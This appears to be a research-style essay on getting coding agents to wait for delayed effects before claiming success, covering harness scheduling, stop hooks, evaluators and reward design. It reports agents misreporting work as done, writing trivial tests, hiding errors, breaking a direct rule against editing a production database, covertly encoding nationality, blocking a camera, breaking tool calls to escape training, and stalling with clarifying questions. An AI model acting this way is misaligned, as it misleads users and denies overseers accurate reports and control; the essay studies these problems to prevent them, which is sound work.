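The monitor stops at a deadline unless the agent has marked it as persistent, and even a persistent monitor ends with the session. Claude Code does not restore it when a user reopens a closed session. A monitor can also miss errors while it is running. If the script prints only lines containing one error name, it prints nothing while errors build up under other names, as they did in Anthropic's production case. If the script also printed regular totals of requests and failures, the absence of error lines would be less misleading.

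### Scheduled wake-ups

Longer waits need a timer. In an example from Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, a user asks the agent to check in 45 minutes whether some tests have passed. The agent creates a one-time task, and the harness starts a new turn when the task is due. A task can also repeat, either at a fixed interval or after a delay of one minute to one hour that the agent chooses each time. If the agent neither sets the next delay nor ends the loop, the harness starts one more turn about 20 minutes later.

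These tasks run only while Claude Code is open and idle. Suppose the agent schedules its billing check for 09:00, but the user closes the terminal overnight and resumes the session at 10:00. Claude Code doesn't restore one-time tasks whose time has passed, so the check never happens, even though the agent promised the user it would. Repeating tasks expire after seven days, so they can't cover the 29 clean nights that the billing job requires.

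Anthropic offers two more durable kinds of task.

| | Session task | Desktop task | Cloud task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the user's computer on | Yes | Yes | No |
| Needs an open session | Yes | No | No |
| Can read the user's local files | Yes | Yes | No, it gets a fresh copy of the code |
| Shortest interval | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 hour |

A cloud task could check the billing job every morning for a month. It runs separately from the session that made the repair, so its instructions must include everything it needs, such as when the repair went live and how to query the charges.

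### Events that start a turn

When nobody knows how long a step will take, an event can trigger the check instead of a timer. A continuous integration system can report a failure to an open Claude Code session, and a merge on GitHub can start a cloud task. In one of Anthropic's examples, a cloud task runs quick checks on a new build, searches the error logs for new problems, and posts a go or no-go message before the deployment window closes.

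This approach works only for effects that produce an event. If nobody has built an alarm for double charges, a double charge will not wake the agent. The event may also be only a proximal signal. A command that Anthropic (2026) added to Claude Code has the agent watch a pull request and push fixes until its checks pass. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) gives a merged pull request as an example of when a timed loop is finished. An agent in either loop may wait for hours and still stop before the billing job has run.

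### A record of what is pending

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described how agents lose track of work that spans several sessions. VentureBeat reported that an agent that joined a project late would see earlier progress and declare the whole job done. To fix this, a first agent wrote a list of more than 200 features the finished program should have, all marked "failing", so an unchecked feature never counted as finished. Later agents worked from that list and a log of earlier sessions.

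The same list could include an entry for each delayed effect, recording the change, when it went live, what to measure and the date to check it. The agent may have to be told to write this entry. Claude Code no longer gives its newer models checklist tools by default, because they can keep track of many steps without a written list, but a separate task that starts the next morning would have little to go on without one.

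The record is safer outside the program doing the work. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, keeps a log of every model call, tool call and result separate from the container where the code runs. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* contrasts this with the older arrangement, in which losing the container meant losing the run.

In public reports, plain logs also worked better than reviving an old session. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 reports of people using recovery features in coding agents and similar systems. Resuming from a saved state fully recovered the run in only 1 of 27 reports. Some sessions came back without their settings, and others resumed only after the user deleted leftover lock files. Logs led to a full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and never failed outright. Most of the reports come from GitHub issues, which people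 open when something breaks, so these counts can't be read as failure rates. The reports also mostly concern crashes and mistakes, and a session may be easier to resume after a planned wait.

### Rules that keep a session open

The harness can also keep the agent from stopping by using a *stop hook*, a check that runs each time the agent finishes responding. Anthropic's guide describes three main forms: a script, a single question to a model, and a second agent that can use tools. If the check fails, the harness gives the agent the reason, and the agent continues working with the full session intact.

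Stop hooks suit conditions that the agent can meet by working, such as passing tests, but they are awkward for waiting. By default, a script has ten minutes to run and a checking agent has 60 seconds, though developers can raise these limits. Claude Code also lets the agent stop after a hook has blocked it eight times in a row without a tool call in between, so an agent held for 18 hours would have to keep calling tools throughout. The hook also runs after the agent has written its message, so a premature claim may already be on the user's screen.

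Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes the goal command, a stop hook with a condition written in ordinary language. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation and classifies the goal as met, not yet met, or impossible. This model can't run commands or open files, so it may accept a noon query showing no double charges as success. A better condition would require a query made after the 02:00 run, with the time visible in the output.

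Goals allow for some waiting. If a background command is still running when a turn ends, the harness postpones the verdict and starts a new turn when the command finishes. It also prompts the agent to look for stuck commands after 30 minutes, an hour after that, and then every two hours. In an idle session, it sends at most three of these prompts before the user's next message, so the last check comes three and a half hours into the wait. If an overnight script hangs after that, it may go unnoticed until the user returns.

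### A separate checking agent

In a follow-up to the November post, an engineer at Anthropic reported that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. To address this, the engineer added a separate agent, an evaluator, that clicked through the running program as a user would. Asked to build a tool for making retro video games, an agent working alone produced games that didn't respond to the player's input. A system with a planner, a builder and an evaluator produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. The planner had also written a much longer specification, so this comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution.

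The evaluator was a poor tester at first. It found real faults, then explained them away and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times, and the evaluator still missed some bugs. But making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

Managed Agents includes a feature of this kind called Outcomes. The user supplies a list of criteria, and a grader with its own context judges the result and sends the agent back to revise it (Anthropic, *Define outcomes*). The agent gets three rounds by default and 20 at most. Unlike the goal command's small model, the grader can gather evidence. In an example from Nowicki and Bhat's *Outcomes* (2026), it opens every web page cited in a research brief and checks every quotation.

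Outcomes limits the number of rounds but has no setting for how long to wait before grading. The grader can mark the work as meeting the criteria or needing revision, or mark the criteria as not applicable, but it has no option for "too early to tell." If one criterion is a night without double charges, a grader that runs before that night may send a working repair back to the agent for revision. A separate checker can therefore catch checks that are missing or wrong, but it can catch checks made too early only if something else delays it. A cloud task could provide that delay by starting the checker after the observation window ends.

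### Judging how much time has passed

A model can't directly sense how much time has passed between two turns, and the next message can look the same after one second as after twelve hours unless it contains a timestamp. An agent with a command line can get the time, but it has to do so on its own initiative. It also has to compare the times it sees. The model in Anthropic's production case failed to do this when it blamed the earlier alert.

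Anthropic's pages on goals and scheduling include no measurements of how accurately its models judge elapsed time. A program keeps time for a scheduled task, so the agent or user only has to choose when it runs. A user can also write a time limit into a goal's condition, but the agent then reports its own progress against that limit, and the small model judges it from the conversation. Resuming a session also resets the goal's timer. It is therefore safer to handle an 18-hour window by recording the start time and scheduling a task than by telling the agent to wait 18 hours.

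### An agent that spoiled its own test

Waiting doesn't help if the agent has interfered with what it is waiting to observe. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a case from Zabriskie, an app for live music fans. Every 60 seconds, a background job looked for scheduled shows whose start time had passed and marked them "live", which sent notifications and opened a chat. The job had already failed several times, once for two days before anyone noticed.

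On 2 April 2026, a concert began but the app still listed it as scheduled. The job was skipping any show that lacked a start time or venue coordinates. Meiklejohn told Claude Code that the band was on stage and the app wasn't working. The agent repaired the code, but it also set the show to "live" by hand in the production database, although Meiklejohn had told it several times never to change the database that way.

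The job looked only at scheduled shows, so it would now ignore this concert, and the agent could no longer use the concert to test the repair. If the agent had scheduled a check for an hour later, it would have found the show live and might have wrongly credited its own code.

The agent had some reason to hurry because users were waiting. But the job ran every minute, so if the agent had deployed the repair first, it could have seen about a minute later whether the repair worked, and still corrected the record by hand if it hadn't. If deployment was too slow for that, the agent could have corrected the record first and reported the repair as pending until the next night's concert. The feature failed that night too, for a different reason. The database contained two entries for the concert, and the job switched on the empty duplicate first, so fans who had signed up for the real entry got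 no notification.

The agent said, when asked, that it had broken the rule because it put urgency first. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the behaviour was common. Of the 64 incidents in Meiklejohn's log, 31 involved shipping untested work and 19 involved breaking a rule the agent knew.

### Whether the harness makes training unnecessary

Meiklejohn concluded that written rules don't work on agents and that only automatic checks do. A hook that blocked direct writes to the database would have preserved the test on 2 April, however urgent the agent thought the work was. Automatic checks can also enforce waiting. Amazon's pipelines automatically hold every change for its bake time, and a harness could withhold the label "complete" in the same way. Such a check works immediately with any model and needs no training.

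A mandatory wait works best when someone already knows what to watch. It would not have widened the narrow search in Anthropic's production case. The right length also varies too much for one setting to suit every change. A corrected date format needs no wait, while the billing job needs a month. Developers can write a rule for each kind of change, but only for the kinds they have thought of.

In the later *Babysitting the Agent* (2026), Meiklejohn reports adding 52 automatic checks in two weeks, each in response to a specific incident. The agent wrongly claimed that something worked in 11 of the 22 incidents he logged in the first week and 16 of the 34 in the second. Each check stopped the fault it was written for, but then a different one appeared. In one redesign, 543 tests passed, but the main image was a black rectangle and visitors couldn't click on the cards. The log covers only one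 developer's work and doesn't measure how much the agent did each week, so it can't show whether the checks lowered the overall rate of faults. Many of the faults could also have been found by looking properly, without waiting.

Rules can also become unnecessary as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to finish tasks early as it neared its context limit, so engineers made the harness restart it with a clean context. This behavior was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, and the engineer who built the evaluator removed the restarts. A fixed observation window could become outdated in the same way if later models choose better ones. The agent would still need the timer, because even a better model can't observe charges that won't occur until tomorrow.

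The harness therefore has to provide a way to wait, but when no existing rule fits, the agent can better choose what to watch and for how long. Good instructions might be enough to teach the agent to make that choice. Neither Meiklejohn nor Anthropic's engineers compared instructions with training, so their experience doesn't show whether training would work better. Training would need the same mechanisms, because an agent can learn to schedule a check only in an environment that has a scheduler and lets the waiting time pass, either in real time or on a simulated clock.

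## When the training reward is paid

An agent with a scheduler and a clock will not learn to wait if training scores its work before the scheduled check. Published training methods for coding agents usually score it that early, taking the reward from tests run when the session ends.

### Payment at hand-in

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement formally. An attempt is a sequence of states and actions that ends in a state *s*ₙ, and the verifier gives that final state a reward *R* of 0 or 1. Nothing that happens after *s*ₙ can change *R*. If the repaired billing job charges a customer twice the following week, the repair still counts as a success in training.

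The algorithm then compares several attempts at the same task. With *K* attempts, the *advantage* of attempt *k* is its own reward minus the average reward of the others:

*A*ₖ = *R*ₖ − (sum of the other rewards) / (*K* − 1)

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose an agent attempts the billing repair four times and passes the tests once. The passing attempt gets an advantage of 1 and each of the others gets −1/3. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the closing message of the passing attempt becomes more likely regardless of its content. If all four attempts pass, every advantage is zero, even if the agent scheduled a morning check in one attempt and announced success immediately in the other three.

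Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, reviewed more than 50 papers published between 2018 and 2025. For repairing programs and resolving reported issues, they recommend a reward based on running the code and its tests whenever tests exist. Such a reward is deterministic and does not depend on a model's judgement. They sort rewards into five types of signal: execution, coverage, similarity to a reference answer, retrieval quality, and the preferences of people or models. None of their definitions involves observing the software after deployment. Because testing a whole repository takes a lot of resources, some systems instead reward similarity to a known solution, which is even further from observing the software's effects.

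When researchers in this field write about "delayed" rewards, they usually mean rewards that still arrive by the end of the session. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls the test result delayed because it arrives after tens or hundreds of steps.

In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Yuqian Fu reports that some agents under this kind of training reasoned about which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy ones, and declared the task done as soon as those passed. Fu distinguishes this from *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, because the agents did not alter the grader or hard-code the expected answers. In Fu's explanation, the agent uses its guess about the grader as its definition of finished. Forcing the agent to continue, or giving it better examples to imitate, helped a lot.

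These are one engineer's notes, without counts, and Fu says the cause is still unclear. But the explanation would also fit premature claims of success. An agent that has learned what graders check has no reason to look at the following night's charges if no grader has ever checked them.

### An evaluator who sees part of the outcome

Some rewards come from people instead of tests. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), evaluators compare pairs of attempts, and training favours whatever they prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out what this training produces when evaluators see only part of what happened.

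Let *G* be the true value of an attempt. The evaluator judges the attempt by its apparent value, *G*_obs, which is an average over everything the evaluator believes might have happened, given what was visible. Training maximises the average of *G*_obs. The overestimation error of an attempt is max(0, *G*_obs − *G*). A policy, or way of behaving, shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher, whether or not there is any intention to deceive.

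In one example, an agent has to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards, and the evaluator reads only a log. The agent can write its command so that error messages are discarded. The following numbers are invented for illustration. The installation works half the time, and a working installation is worth 6. A failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user has no error message to help diagnose the problem.

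| | True value if it works | True value if it fails | True average | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors shown | 6 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| Errors hidden | 6 | −5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The apparent average for hidden errors depends on how the evaluator interprets an empty log. Here the evaluator thinks the agent probably never tried to install CUDA, which is worth 0, and puts the chance of a hidden failure at only 20%. A hidden failure therefore appears to be worth −1, and the average appears to be 2.5. Training would favour hiding errors even though hiding them makes the user worse off. Honest logging would score higher only if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above 80%.

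Lang and colleagues also define *overjustification*, in which an agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. Their example is an agent that prints a long log the user does not want, to show that an installation worked. They prove that if this training selects a policy that is not truly the best, and would not have selected the best one, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same state always looks the same to the evaluator. An agent being trained to wait could also show overjustification, by running needless checks because evaluators like to see them.

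An evaluator who scores the billing repair at noon also has a partial view, because they can't see what will happen that night. The agent can't see it either, so it has no known failure to hide. But training can still favour repairs whose faults surface late. For example, a repair that catches an error and queues the invoice for tomorrow produces a cleaner log today than one that lets the error appear.

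One remedy is to model what evaluators believe and correct for it. In three of four small simulated cases, this led to the best policy where ordinary training had not. It requires knowing those beliefs, and sometimes two different sets of values would produce the same preferences, so no amount of feedback could distinguish them. Lang and colleagues also mention combining a few full evaluations with many partial ones that take fewer resources. For delayed effects, this could mean watching a random sample of changes for the whole observation window and scoring the rest when they are submitted.

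### Feedback after simulated consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what changes when evaluators learn the outcome before giving a rating. They trained shopping assistants to advise customers choosing among three products. Only the assistant could see every product's features. In ordinary RLHF, evaluators gave a rating at the end of the conversation. In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), they gave it after a model had simulated the purchase and shown whether the product met the customer's requirement.

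The simulator generated the outcome without access to the conversation, so the assistant could influence what the customer bought, but its words could not directly bias the simulator toward a better result.

The assistants were two small, old models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and a larger Llama model played the customer, the evaluator and the simulator. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons. Liang and colleagues scored the customer's true benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. During training with immediate ratings, satisfaction rose and true benefit fell below zero. The assistant learned, for example, to claim that televisions had a resolution they lacked. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction and true benefit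 rose together.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of the Llama-3-8B assistant.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome were almost identical, so an evaluator who saw only those ratings could not have told the harmful assistant from the useful one. Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. On hallucination tests unrelated to shopping, the average score was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

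This is good evidence that the timing of feedback alone can change how honest a model becomes, but it is weaker evidence about software. The shop had a complete table of correct answers, so the simulator could check whether a product met the requirement. A simulated night of billing can run in seconds, but it contains only the faults that its builders reproduced. If they also assumed that no two customers share an invoice number, the faulty repair would pass the simulation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect may need more adaptive simulations.

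### Rewards from real use

Real outcomes avoid the simulator's blind spots, but they are scarce. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, collected 38,241 conversations between users and coding agents and divided them into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's declaration that it had finished. They measured *code survival*, the share of a segment's code that remains in the final merged change:

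survival = lines still present in the merged change / all lines the segment added or modified

If an agent wrote 80 lines and 60 remained at the merge, the survival score is 0.75. This score assigns credit more precisely than the merge result does, because several conversations can contribute to one pull request and users often add their own fixes before merging. Only 4% of the segments had a survival score, and 6% had a merge result.

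To use the other segments, the researchers had a language model label each one for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. They then trained a *critic*, a model that scores an agent's work, to predict these labels, along with survival where it was known. Critics trained on survival predicted real outcomes better than critics trained on merges. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks scored between 0.45 and 0.48 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, so benchmark training did not help them predict success with users.

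Survival in this sense is measured only up to the merge, so it doesn't cover the first night's billing. It is also no more reliable than the code review before the merge. Where projects merge an agent's change within two minutes, nearly all of its code will survive regardless of quality.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer coding model on users' responses to the model's work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it again. In a comparison between versions, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues do not state how long an edit had to last to count as having stayed.

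An earlier Cursor model, which suggests code as the user types, provides some evidence that such rewards can teach restraint. Cursor reports that after this training the model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

Training can also make an agent too cautious. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because code it had not written could not lower its reward. Editing rates would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not changed the reward. An agent that earned rewards for confirmed success but lost none for endless pending reports could similarly learn to keep reporting its work as pending.

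Most of these responses arrive within an hour of the edit. Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, and is adapting its training to that. Neither code survival nor Cursor's published measures show how a change performs in production.

### Unfinished windows that look like successes

A delayed reward still needs a rule for changes whose observation window has not ended. Online advertising has the same problem. A customer may buy something a month after clicking on an advertisement, so a click with no purchase yet could be a failure or could just be recent. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) handles this by jointly estimating whether the customer will ever buy and how long a purchase takes.

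Let *p* be the probability of an eventual purchase, and suppose the delay follows an exponential distribution with rate λ. After an elapsed time *e*, there are two ways to have seen no purchase. Either there will never be one, with probability 1 − *p*, or one is still to come, with probability *p*·exp(−λ*e*). So:

P(no purchase yet) = 1 − *p* + *p*·exp(−λ*e*)

P(a purchase is still to come, given none yet) = *p*·exp(−λ*e*) / [1 − *p* + *p*·exp(−λ*e*)]

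Both *p* and λ can depend on the customer and the advertisement. Training fits them to make the observed purchases, delays and waits without a purchase as likely as possible. A long wait without a purchase then counts as a real failure, while a short one has little influence.

For a software change, the awaited event is a fault, so a change looks successful until one appears. With a fault in place of a purchase, the second formula is the same as the one used earlier for faults that appear at a constant rate. In that example, one change in five is faulty, and faults take six hours on average to appear. A trainer who rewards every change that shows no fault in the first hour will reward 97 of every 100 changes, 17 of them faulty. The trainer could instead give each change that has shown no fault a reward equal to the probability that it is sound, which is 0.825 after one hour and 0.988 after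 18.

The exponential curve often fits the delays badly, for example when a job runs only at night. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) recounts that later researchers estimated the delays without assuming that shape, but that many of their methods were hard to use with a model that updates continuously.

A simpler method, like Cabral and Minku's rule for labelling code changes, gives every case a provisional label and corrects it later. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, studied this at Twitter, where even a five-minute delay in updating the model did serious harm. The system records each advertisement as "no click" straight away and adds a second record marked "click" if a click comes. One hundred advertisements with 20 clicks produce 120 records, of which 16.7% are positive. Dividing the 20 positive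 records by the 100 negative ones recovers the true rate of 20%. In live tests, methods that accounted for the false "no click" records raised revenue per thousand requests by 55% compared with a method that did not.

The choice of provisional label matters more for an agent than for an advertisement, because the label changes what the agent does next. Giving the reward immediately and taking it back after a fault would reinforce premature claims in the meantime. Withholding it until the observation window closes is slower but avoids this.

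Leaving unresolved cases out of training is also risky, because an agent can learn which actions leave its outcome unknown. Cursor used to discard examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make a broken call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept the failure out of its training. Advertising models are less exposed to this problem, since customers are unlikely to delay a purchase to skew the model.

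A very short window, by contrast, can count good work as bad. In an open-source experiment with code suggestions, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer does not accept it within ten seconds. If the programmer takes eleven seconds to consider a good suggestion, the model is trained as though the suggestion were bad.

### Rewards that arrive for an old policy

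By the time a delayed reward arrives, training may have changed the model that earned it. Reinforcement learning works best *on-policy*, when the rewards come from the same version of the model that is being updated. Cursor gives this as a main reason for its five-hour cycle. On that schedule, training would produce three newer versions during an 18-hour window, and about 139 during the 29 clean nights that the billing job needs.

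Algorithms can correct for the difference by weighting each old action by how much more or less likely the current model is to take it. Multiplying these weights together over a long session produces extreme values. The training attempts that Cui and colleagues measured averaged about 47 turns. If the current model were 5% more likely to make each of those 47 choices, the whole attempt would get a weight of about 10. If it were 5% less likely, the weight would be about 0.09. A few old attempts could then dominate an update. Cui and colleagues instead weight each step separately and limit each weight's effect, which keeps training stable but corrects for the difference only approximately.

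A trainer can avoid the problem by freezing the model until every reward has arrived. This uses little computing power because many attempts can wait at once, but 100 updates with an 18-hour window would take 75 days of waiting. If software can reproduce the effects, a simulated clock gives on-policy rewards within minutes instead.

### Credit for one action among many

Even an accurate, prompt reward does not show which action deserved it. If the billing job fails overnight, the cause could be the first edit, the last edit or the decision not to test duplicate invoice numbers.

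Cui and colleagues divide the credit among actions by measuring progress during the session. A second copy of the working environment repeats each code change and runs the tests while the agent keeps working in the first. An action that makes more of the required tests pass gets extra reward, and an action that breaks working features loses some. Earlier actions also receive part of this adjustment, with 18% going to the step just before the change and about 7% to the step ten before it. Running the second copy in parallel added only about two seconds to each attempt.

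The extra credit depends on tests that return results immediately, so it cannot reward progress toward an effect that has not happened yet. After a delayed failure, a trainer could still replay the agent's edits one at a time, run the nightly job on each version, and find the edit that introduced the fault. But replaying edits would not show the value of a check that the agent never ran.

### Predicting the reward

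Another way to shorten the wait is to estimate the final result early. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stop an agent partway through a task and have a judge model score the unfinished work. A stronger model first compares past attempts whose test results are known, then writes weighted criteria for the task, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug before editing. During training, the judge applies these criteria and nobody runs the tests.

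With Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, this method reached 51.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.7% for training on complete attempts, and used about half as many tokens. The difference in scores is small, though, and when the researchers compared pairs of attempts, the judge and the tests agreed on which was better only 60% to 65% of the time. With a reward that is wrong so often, an agent could easily learn habits that merely raise the judge's scores.

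The same method could predict whether a change will still be working in a month, if the criteria came from old changes with known histories. Wang and colleagues' benchmark-trained critics failed, which suggests that those histories would have to come from real use. To collect them, someone would still need to watch enough changes for the full month, and keep doing so as the agents themselves change.

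### The case against rewarding outcomes

Using simulated, predicted or observed rewards assumes that a good later result means good work. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that training on later results can also teach an agent to influence how those results look.

Suppose that at noon the billing agent edits the query for the next 09:00 check to leave out some charges. The edit brings no reward by itself, but the check then finds nothing wrong, and ordinary training credits the edit with the morning's reward. Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. Overseers may not notice, because each step can look harmless.

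Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the reward now plus the expected rewards later. *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA) removes the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's opinion:

ordinary training: maximise *r*(now) + expected future rewards

MONA: maximise *r*(now) + *r*(approval)

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what follows. The reward for the altered query would depend only on what the overseer thought of it at noon. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under this objective, unlike an ordinary agent, has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent under this objective still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action, so MONA does not prevent single-step hacks.

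The researchers tested the idea in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them but solved little of the problem. With MONA, it received less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and the pattern held in ten runs of each. The researchers had first told the model to program badly so that training could improve its performance.

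In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Under MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decision. The third setting was a grid world in which an agent could use one box to block a camera and then collect a second reward. Agents that planned further ahead learned to do this, but the myopic agent did not.

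In a further experiment relevant to delayed reward, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and used the observed result as the approval. The agent under training no longer gained from its own later actions, but it learned to influence the copy, and the hidden signal returned. They conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good, not on how it turns out, and name RLHS as a method at risk of the same problem.

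The table applies their argument to the designs in this section.

| Reward | What the agent could influence | Exposure to multi-step hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at hand-in | Anything the tests rely on during the session | Yes, within the session |
| Code survival | What users and reviewers keep | Yes, up to the merge |
| Cursor's live training | Later behaviour of users | Yes, until the response arrives |
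| RLHS | Decisions of the simulated customer | Yes, but not through features missing from the simulation |
| Early prediction by Yao and colleagues | The judge's view of the unfinished work | Yes, within the part it scores |
| MONA | The overseer's view of one action | No, though one action can still mislead |

Designs that give a provisional reward and correct it later are outcome-based, because the correction depends on what happened. Chapelle's model changes how a trainer interprets silence, but it doesn't make it harder for an agent to cause that silence by disabling an alarm.

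The first row weakens the objection as an argument for keeping the reward at hand-in. The agents that wrote trivial tests received their whole reward within a two-step session, so ending scoring at hand-in does not prevent multi-step hacking. It gives an agent less time to act on the evidence, but it also removes evidence that might expose a bad repair. Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with in live use because real users complain when a model has not done what they wanted. However, Farquhar and colleagues worry most about faults that users miss, and complaints don't protect against those.

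Trainers can limit the danger by separating the agent from the measurement, as Incident-Arena does. For a billing task, the trainer could read charges from the payment provider instead of through a query in the agent's code. Such barriers block only the ways of influencing the measurement that somebody has thought of, and an agent that must return to check its own work still needs some access to the system.

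MONA also has drawbacks. An agent cannot learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognize as good, such as the move in AlphaGo's 2016 match that looked like a blunder to expert players. Shorter steps are easier to judge but restrict the agent more. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, preferring better monitoring. Their experiments with language models had only two steps. Neither their advice nor these experiments settle how to train the much more capable agents of late 2026.

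How well an agent learns to wait would depend mostly on the overseer's foresight. An overseer who knows the billing job runs at 02:00 can approve, at noon, a plan to check the results at 09:00 the next day, and the agent can learn to schedule such checks without any delayed reward. The overseer's knowledge can come from past incidents, provided the score for an attempt does not depend on that attempt's own result. But an overseer who thinks a passing build is enough will approve an immediate claim of success, and under MONA the next morning's double charges would never lower the reward for that claim.

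## How training can score the agent's report

Rewarding an agent for working software does not make its report about that software more truthful. *EnvOpt* (2026), a study of training environments for agents, describes two runs in which an agent had to deliver audio clips by an authorised route and report the status accurately. In each run the agent tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the call. In one run the agent apologised for the error, while in the other it told the user that it had delivered the clips. The agent later got permission and finished the job in both runs. Both runs received the full reward because the verifier checked only the choice of clips and the delivery receipt.

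Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders that read the agent's report may rate one that admits partial work below one that claims complete work. Training would then discourage agents from admitting that their work is incomplete.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, recommend scoring the work and the report separately. They propose comparing an overstated report, a faithful one and one that hedges too much, all based on the same record of work. The work should get the same credit each time, and only the report's score should change. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin's startup with a stand-in client, which took 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. A faithful report would have given the test result and added that startup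 in the real program still needed checking. Withdrawing the whole claim would have avoided the error but also left out the valid test result.

Separate scores also show how much an agent gains from the wording of its report. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, replaced every final report by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with "success" and left the rest of each run unchanged. Both models' scores fell because the benchmark also checks whether the report matches the outcome.

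### Three allowed reports

When an effect is delayed, the agent needs a report that claims neither success nor failure. The table shows one possible scheme, where *c* is the penalty for falsely claiming success and *d* is the share of credit lost by waiting.

| Report | What it must contain | Score for the work | Score for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success observed | A measurement covering the observation window | 1 − *d* if the effect holds, otherwise 0 | −*c* if the claim is false, otherwise 0 |
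| Pending until a named time | The change made, the planned measurement and the time of the check | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| Failed | The observation that shows the failure | 0 | 0 |

An agent that claims success without waiting gets the full credit of 1 if the effect holds, but risks the same penalty if it doesn't. After its 09:00 check, the billing agent can report either a failure or that the first night was clean and more nights are still to come.

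Without the pending report, even an honest agent might claim success too soon. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines truthfulness as saying what is true, and honesty as saying what one believes. Under this definition, an answer is honest if it names the outcome the agent considers most likely, so an agent that is 60% sure its repair worked could honestly answer "fixed" when asked to choose between "fixed" and "not fixed".

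### When waiting pays

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Let *q* be the probability that the effect holds after a good proximal signal. Suppose that an agent that waits always returns, sees the true outcome and reports it. The two choices have these expected values:

claim success now: *q* − *c*(1 − *q*)

wait and report truthfully: *q*(1 − *d*)

Waiting is worth more than claiming success at once when *c* > *qd*/(1 − *q*). If *q* is 0.9 and waiting reduces the credit by 5%, the penalty has to exceed 45% of the task's value. With no penalty, claiming at once is always worth more if waiting reduces the credit at all.

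| Probability that the effect holds | Penalty needed if waiting costs 5% | Penalty needed if waiting forfeits all credit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 9 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 19 |
| 99% | 4.95 | 99 |

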